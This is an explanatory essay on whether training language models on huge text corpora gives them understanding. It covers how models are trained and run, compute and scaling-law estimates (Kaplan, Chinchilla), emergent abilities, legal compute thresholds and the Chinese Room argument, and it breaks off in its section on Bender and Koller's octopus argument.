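# Does training on vast amounts of text produce understanding? The size of the data versus the process that produces the answers

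## Training data, parameters and the process of answering

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To make one, developers take a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it on trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The resulting models answer questions, translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over whether the models understand any of the text they handle. Both sides cite the volume of training text, some to explain what the models can do and others as a reason to think that the models only repeat it.

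Most developers publish little about how they build their models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Its developers released the training data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished model (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Most of the figures below are for the larger of its two sizes, which has 32 billion adjustable numbers.

### From text to a trained model

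A model's corpus is the text that developers train it on. A program first splits the corpus into tokens, the units that a model processes and generates. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a piece need not mean anything on its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

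Training then consists mostly of predicting the next token. In an example from *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024), the model receives "the cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, "mat", and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that "mat" received. A probability of 20 percent gives a penalty of 1.61, and 50 percent gives 0.69. For each parameter, or adjustable number that training sets, the program works out which small change would lower the penalty, and makes it. Olmo 3 32B processed about 8 million tokens between adjustments, so the 5.5 trillion tokens of this first stage, pretraining, amount to some 650,000 adjustments. Corpora can grow so large because the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to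 label the examples.

Olmo 3 32B then went through two shorter training stages of 100 billion tokens each. The first was weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and the second included many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the magazine The Argument, gives an example from GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", the base model continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire, without naming anyone.

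Post-training turns a base model into one that answers questions. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. In training on human feedback, people rate the model's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable; Olmo 3 uses a related method that works from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model generates many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that these attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Most of that length is chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer.

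The column in The Argument objects to the journalist Tyler Austin Harper's description of such models as making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and it credits almost all of their intelligent behaviour to post-training. A reader replied that post-training only shifts the probabilities and that nearly all the information sits in the base model. Both are partly right. At every stage, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, but after post-training those probabilities no longer estimate how the corpus would continue and instead favour responses that raters or checking programs approved.

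Olmo 3 mostly supports the view that a model's ability comes from pretraining on vast amounts of text. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the pretraining corpus. The 32B base model already scored 80.6 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. However, its developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage of training, so the base model is not purely a product of web text.

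### One forward pass

A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers once and produces the next token. If each word is one token, the earlier example "the cat sat on the" has five tokens, and one forward pass produces the sixth.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In Olmo 3 32B, the list has 5,120 entries. At this point both occurrences of "the" have the same vector, which reflects the word in general but nothing about this sentence.

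The five vectors then pass through 64 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its 40 attention heads work in parallel, computing how relevant each earlier token is and adding a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the current vector. The vector for the last "the" can thus gain the information that the sentence concerns a cat, and that the cat sat on something. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bank", whose vector shifts towards "riverbank" when "water", "mud" and "fish" occur nearby. The other part, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer. By the final layer, the vectors for the two occurrences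 of "the" are quite different, because the first had no earlier words to draw on.

At the end the model converts the vector of the last token into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

"Mat" might receive a high probability, and "sofa" and "floor" lower ones. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on six tokens instead of five. The model never searches its training text during this process, and its parameters stay fixed. The training text can affect the answer only through the parameter values set during training.

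### Four quantities that "size" can mean

When people call a model large, they may mean any of four quantities that vary separately: the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the computation used in training, or the computation used to produce a particular answer.

Olmo 3 32B has 32 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens per parameter. It uses all its parameters in every forward pass. Many recent models instead use a mixture of experts, a design that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token. As a result, only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

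Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, gives the standard estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, costs twice as much, by the convention that *DAiSy* (2026) also follows, and so adds four. For Olmo 3 32B the formula gives $6 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 5.5 \times 10^{12}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Reinforcement learning adds forward passes of its own, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts them, since the model has to generate the attempts before it can learn from them. The estimate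 also leaves out everything before the final run: Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82 percent of the processor hours spent on the Olmo 3 family.

Answering uses only the forward pass, so each token takes about $2N$ operations, or $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ for Olmo 3 32B. Attention adds a little, and more as the text grows longer. A 10,000-token chain of thought takes about $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, and about 1.7 billion answers of that length would match the computation used in pretraining. A 100-token reply uses a hundredth as much computation as a 10,000-token one, although the model, its training data and its parameters are the same.

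The table compares Olmo 3 with three larger open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The data and parameter figures come from Ettinger and colleagues, *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the formulas above.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Parameters | Active per token | Training compute (operations) | Operations per token of answer |
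|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |

Kimi K2 has about thirty times as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B but does the same amount of arithmetic per token. The two DeepSeek models differ little in data but almost sixfold in parameters. The gap in their ability depends on the task. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports comparable results on reasoning tasks when the smaller model is allowed more tokens to think with.

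Models with the same number of parameters can also be trained on different amounts of data. The updated reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B are the same size, but Qwen 3 trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo scored higher on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), and lower on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (57.5 against 67.3). This is not a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in post-training and data quality, but it shows that token count alone is a rather weak predictor of performance.

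### One number, two arguments

Developers often advertise the size of their models. Kimi (2026) introduced Kimi K3 under the heading "An Open 3T-Class Model" and called it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Schüle argues that a certain size is necessary, because storing information takes room and because a network of very simple elements needs many of them to form working sub-procedures. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws, formulas that estimate a model's prediction error from its parameters, data or compute. By this reasoning, a model trained on so much text must have become capable.

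The size of the training data can also be an argument against understanding. The larger the corpus, the more likely it is to contain the answer to any given question, and the more parameters a model has, the more of those answers it can store, so it need only repeat them. Keller and Eisenmann recount that when GPT-4 matched people on established psychological tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, critics replied that the tests were probably in its training data.

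Doubling the training corpus strengthens the arguments on both sides of the debate about understanding. The token count measures how much text went into training, but the two sides disagree about what happens in the forward pass, the computation that produces each token of an answer.

### Why a simple objective does not settle the matter

One shortcut is to judge a model's computation by its training task, and to assume that because predicting the next token sounds trivial, whatever does it must be trivial too. Keller and Eisenmann cite the researcher David Leslie, who concludes that because models join symbols by probability, they lack a basic capacity for meaning.

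The inference fails because the penalty depends only on the output probabilities. Two networks that give "mat" the same probability get the same penalty, even if one has stored the phrase and the other has combined information about cats, sitting and furniture. Predicting well across a whole corpus also means doing well at many different tasks that appear as text. Schüle's examples include "what is the capital of France?", where the next token is "Paris", and a request to translate "sea otter" into French.

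An n-gram model, the older kind of language model, counts how often each short sequence of words occurs and predicts from those counts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-word sequences, as Schüle notes, but a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens can contain at most 5.5 trillion of them. A table of counts would be blank for nearly every ten-word sequence a user might type, which is why n-gram models typically use only about the last three words. A modern model assigns sensible probabilities to sequences that never occurred in its corpus, so it must do something other than look up counts in a complete table.

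The process that produces a model's answers could still be shallow. A model might combine memorized fragments with rules of thumb that exploit loose correlations. Beckmann and Queloz, who argue that models do have forms of understanding, grant that models use such methods alongside more sophisticated ones. Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution, where the simple criterion of survival and reproduction produced territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison shows that a simple criterion can lead to complex machinery. Researchers have to test a particular model and look inside it to find out whether next-token prediction has done so for a particular task.

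### Senses of "understanding"

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "understanding" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, distinguish several meanings and illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a lookup table, which pairs times with measured distances. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. EQUATION gets 76 percent of the test questions right, compared with 83 percent for LOOK-UP, because the formula ignores air resistance.

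If understanding means performing reliably, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, at least on this test. A test using times that aren't in the table would reverse the result, so anyone who judges understanding by performance has to decide how wide a range of questions the test should cover.

If understanding is an internal grasp of how things depend on one another, EQUATION understands more, whatever the scores, because it contains the relation between time and distance. Philosophers define this kind of understanding in different ways. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) requires a model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps both to predict and to compress the data. The more accurate and compact the model, the deeper the understanding. A bare list of measurements does not meet this requirement because it does not compress the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep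 Learning Systems* (2026) requires an internal model that makes sufficiently accurate predictions because it tracks real features of its target, but does not require the system to reflect on that model.

A further sense of understanding concerns reference, the connection between words and the things they stand for. When a person says "strawberry", the word refers to strawberries because the person has had contact with the fruit, or with other people who have. Some philosophers hold that language models inherit this connection from the people who wrote the training text. Others reply that reference requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

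Finally, some people reserve "understanding" for beings with conscious experience. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted account of such experience or way to measure it. The dispute about data and computation can proceed without settling whether a model feels anything, because no token count, test score or description of a forward pass would settle that.

There are four main positions in that dispute. The size view is that data, parameters or training compute are a fair measure of a model's ability. The deflationary view is that models only reproduce statistical patterns of text and do not understand it. The performance view is that what a system can do settles whether it understands, however it does it. The process view is that whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers. A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone who judges by performance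 may well use size to forecast it, and a deflationist may accept the process view and expect the process to turn out shallow.

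## The case for measuring ability by size

A developer can estimate how well a language model will predict text before training it, knowing little more than how many parameters it will have and how many tokens it will be trained on. People who measure ability by size argue that if predicting text well takes knowledge and skill, the same quantities should also indicate ability.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, the average penalty for its next-token predictions on text it had not seen in training. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the parameters cut it by the same fraction, about 5 percent, as long as data and training time were not the limit. Whether the network was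 deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

The paper also recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, fits that pattern, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or about one token per parameter.

A few months after Gopher, a DeepMind team that included some of the researchers behind it found that the advice was wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

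$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "the cat sat on the" has several reasonable continuations. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is that from limited data. $A$ and $B$ scale these two terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

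The fit implies that, as the compute budget grows, parameters and tokens should increase at about the same rate. Hoffmann's team attributed the earlier result largely to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. The 2020 experiments had not matched this schedule to the length of each run, so models trained on fewer tokens performed worse than they could have, and extra data looked less useful than it was.

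The team tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, on almost five times as much text. The last three rows of the table come from putting both models into the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
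| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Compared with Gopher, having fewer parameters raised Chinchilla's loss by 0.031, but training on more text lowered it by 0.088. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with about 67.5 percent to Gopher's 60 percent. Gopher had more parameters and the two models used nearly the same compute, so neither measure would have predicted Chinchilla's lead.

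The constants are less certain than their decimals suggest. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the formula again. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. These values still predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but by 0.026 instead of 0.057. Under the original constants, a model with infinitely many parameters trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's, but under the refitted constants it would beat Chinchilla.

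### From prediction error to ability

Loss is an average over every token in a test text. A gap of 0.057 means that Chinchilla gives the actual next token a probability about 6 percent higher, in relative terms, than Gopher does (taking a geometric average). It isn't obvious why that difference should make a model better at exams.

*Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on an advocacy site about the dangers of AI, uses the example of a medical report on a patient who has become confused and developed tremors. The report goes on to describe the level of ammonia in the patient's blood, and a model has to predict whether the next word is "elevated" or "normal". The doctor who wrote that word only had to copy down a measurement, but the model does not have the measurement, so it will predict better if its parameters capture something about how illness affects the body.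 The same holds for predicting the last line of a proof or the output of a computer program.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes this argument further than most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large corpus. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens. A token predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one predicted with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pachocki proposes that companies compare their models by loss and use loss in shared safety standards.

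A refined version of the size view holds that parameters and data matter because they lower the loss, and the loss indicates ability. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the two still correlate.

However, averaging hides particular abilities. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it raises the probability the model gives the right token from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss falls by $\ln(90)/100{,}000$, or 0.000045, roughly a thousandth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. That drop is too small to notice on the loss curve, even though the model has learned the skill.

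In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected cases where larger models seemed to have abilities that smaller ones lacked, and called these abilities emergent. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for instance, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy jumped at about 13 billion parameters. If such jumps are real, a smooth scaling law does not predict them.

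Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The skill improves steadily, while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, most of the suddenness disappeared.

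That explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even with smoother scoring. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well, which is a reason to measure loss rather than parameter count. A smooth curve also doesn't help much if nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at each point. When OpenAI published the loss of its models in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which value (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

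### Why larger models learn more

A larger model might do better because it can represent more complicated procedures, or because it needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) add a third explanation, that common tasks crowd out rare ones in a small model.

Huang and colleagues start from the scaling formula. With unlimited data, the data term vanishes but the parameter term does not, so a small model always keeps some loss that a larger one can remove. They give the exponents as 0.46 and 0.51, which appear to be Hoffmann's figures for a different quantity, how fast parameters and tokens should grow with the budget, but the conclusion holds with the right exponents. If a developer splits a budget between parameters and data in the best way, the data term is $\alpha/\beta$ times the parameter term. With Hoffmann's constants,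 a small model with unlimited data can therefore match a larger one trained with that split only if it has at least about a tenth as many parameters. With the refitted constants, it needs about a seventh. Both figures depend on the formula holding for amounts of data far beyond any experiment, and Huang and colleagues grant that it may not.

To find out what the small model misses, they built an artificial problem from 32 tasks, some common and some rare. Each task requires several features, which are patterns the network has to represent, and some features reduce the error more than others. They proved that the best network with room for $n$ features keeps the $n$ with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

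In a simpler case, one task makes up 92 percent of the data and another makes up 8 percent, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has 0.08. A network with room for three features learns only the common task's features, and it needs room for a fourth before it starts to learn the rare task. The smaller network could have represented the rare task, but training favored the common task's features because their utility was higher.

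Training adds a second obstacle because examples of a rare task appear only occasionally. Each one shifts the parameters slightly towards solving the task. In a small network, common tasks rely on the same parameters, and training on them undoes the shift before the next rare example appears. A large network has already learned the common tasks well enough that they barely change its parameters, so the small gains on the rare task add up.

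Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models, using versions of OLMo, an earlier member of the Olmo family, with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks, comparing the rank of two tokens and a form of clock arithmetic, into ordinary training text at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. They held back half of the possible questions for testing. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies, and they answered questions that had never appeared in training, so they had not just memorized the examples. In a 20-million-parameter model, the adjustments from ordinary text often conflicted with those needed for the comparison task, while in a 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost independent.

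These results offer a mechanism for the size view, and they suggest that some differences between small and large models don't come only from how the tasks are scored. They also weaken the view a little. If a small model fails at a task because the task is rare in its training data, a developer can add more examples instead of building a larger model, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were far simpler than medicine or law.

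### Comparing models made by different methods

All of this evidence comes from models built and trained in the same way. Hoffmann's constants describe one network design trained on one kind of corpus with one way of splitting text into tokens, so they are not a basis for comparing a 2022 model with one from 2026.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made that kind of comparison possible. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, assigning each model an ability and each test a difficulty so that together they reproduced the scores as closely as possible. Nothing in this step involved training compute. Afterwards they related the ability score $S$ to training compute $C$:

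$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is the gain from more compute with the same method, and $b$ is the quality of the method. Models of different sizes within a generation of Meta's Llama share their data and algorithms, so $k$ can be estimated by comparing them. The average estimate over three generations was 0.168. Among the best models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

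The estimate is very uncertain because each generation supplied only four models, and the plausible range of improvement runs from none to fiftyfold a year. Still, the same numbers show how much improved methods can add beyond the effect of size. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in 2025. Closing that gap with compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute at the average slope, about 190 times at the steepest of the three Llama slopes, and about 6,000 times at the flattest. Part of GPT-5's score also comes from the long chains of thought it writes before answering, and training compute does not include the computation used to write them.

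Loss has a similar problem, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, responded to Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. The table shows some of the figures behind that judgement, taken from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The ability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues.

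| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within one company. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but span 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but ranks third in ability. A limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so almost all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates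 a near doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning.

Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. 机器之心 notes that gains in ability scores did not speed up by nearly as much, so a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability scores.

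According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years, and that loss is now a far better indicator of what a model can do than total training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion started by backslashN (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could still have used more.

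### Ability without a human corpus

AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind presented in 2017, is an extreme case of ability that does not depend on the amount of human data. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned partly from a large library of human games, and after it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some people objected that it owed its strength to imitation. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games. It played against itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves favoured by a search of possible continuations. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* recounts that it overtook the best human players within three days.

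In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves of expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it at Go. Low prediction error on human records measured how well the network had captured human play, which was not the best play available.

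Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could play unlimited practice games and score them without help. Most subjects people write about can't be checked this way. Mathematics and programming come closer, and developers of language models now use a similar method for them in reinforcement learning.

AlphaGo Zero also used a great deal of compute. In those three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, simulating about 1,600 continuations for each move. At 200 moves a game, that makes more than a trillion evaluations of positions. The program used compute to generate its own data instead of learning from a human corpus, so it is evidence against measuring ability by the size of the human corpus, but much weaker evidence against measuring it by compute.

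### What compute still predicts

Defenders of the size view can accept all of this and argue that it concerns the wrong quantity, because the final training run accounts for only part of the compute a developer uses. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. The records of Olmo 3 are consistent with this, since experiments and failed runs took most of the processor time. Better algorithms therefore depend partly on the compute developers use to find them.

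Some algorithmic improvements also work only at scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. The design might save 10 percent in a training run of $10^{20}$ operations and make a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient. A company that adopts it and also trains larger models will then record a fourfold algorithmic gain, most of which it would not have had without the extra compute. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method helps equally at every scale, and they did not have enough data to test this. It is therefore hard to turn the claim that algorithms have dominated into exact shares for algorithms and compute.

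Size predicts ability well when the method is held fixed. Within each Llama generation, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 points on average, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A developer can rely on this pattern to choose between two sizes of the same design, but it isn't reliable for comparing models from different companies or years, which is usually what people are doing when they cite a model's size in public.

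### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws classify models by the amount of compute used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Compute was a sensible choice because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

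A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability every year. If efficiency improves sixfold annually, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations to train in one year needs about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ the next and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ the year after. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic, said in December 2026 that a threshold of $10^{26}$ alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers, and McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

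David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure would burden smaller companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his estimate that leading models use around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure unless other companies train much less efficiently or Anthropic's largest models are among the exceptions.

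Lowering the threshold tenfold would also not help for long, because at a sixfold yearly gain, better methods would make up the difference in about 15 months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pretraining comes to $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the standard formula, would need only a little post-training to cross the lower threshold but is far below the higher one. A law that uses compute to decide which models to test, and then bases its requirements on the results, would depend less on setting the right threshold.

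## The case that text alone cannot give understanding

According to scaling laws, a model trained on more text will predict text better. Someone who holds the deflationary view can accept these laws and still argue that a perfect predictor of text would understand none of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The opposite view still has academic defenders, as the title of *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) shows.

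### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument is decades older than today's language models. In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Such a program could infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

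In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He does not know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

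The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's conclusion is about programs, not machines in general. He considers the brain a machine that understands because of its biology, and he allows that an artificial device with the same causal powers would understand too. His argument also assumes that the program answers perfectly and allows it any rules at all, so neither a more capable model nor a longer rule book refutes him.

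The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block reply that memorizing the rules would create something like a second person in the same head, who could understand Chinese even if the English speaker didn't.

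Other critics distrust the intuition behind the second premise, and the size of modern models gives them some support. A person who had memorized Olmo 3 32B's 32 billion parameters and did one operation per second would need about 2,000 years to produce a single token of its output. Searle's argument is about what is possible in principle, so these numbers don't refute it. But the second premise relies on people's intuition about what would happen in the room, and nobody has a reliable intuition about what would happen if a person did a calculation this long.

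### The octopus

Forty years later, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about learning from data. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the communicative intent behind it, which is what a person uses the expression to get across. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, is the wish that someone open a particular window. A corpus contains expressions without their intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on it cannot learn how expressions relate to intents.

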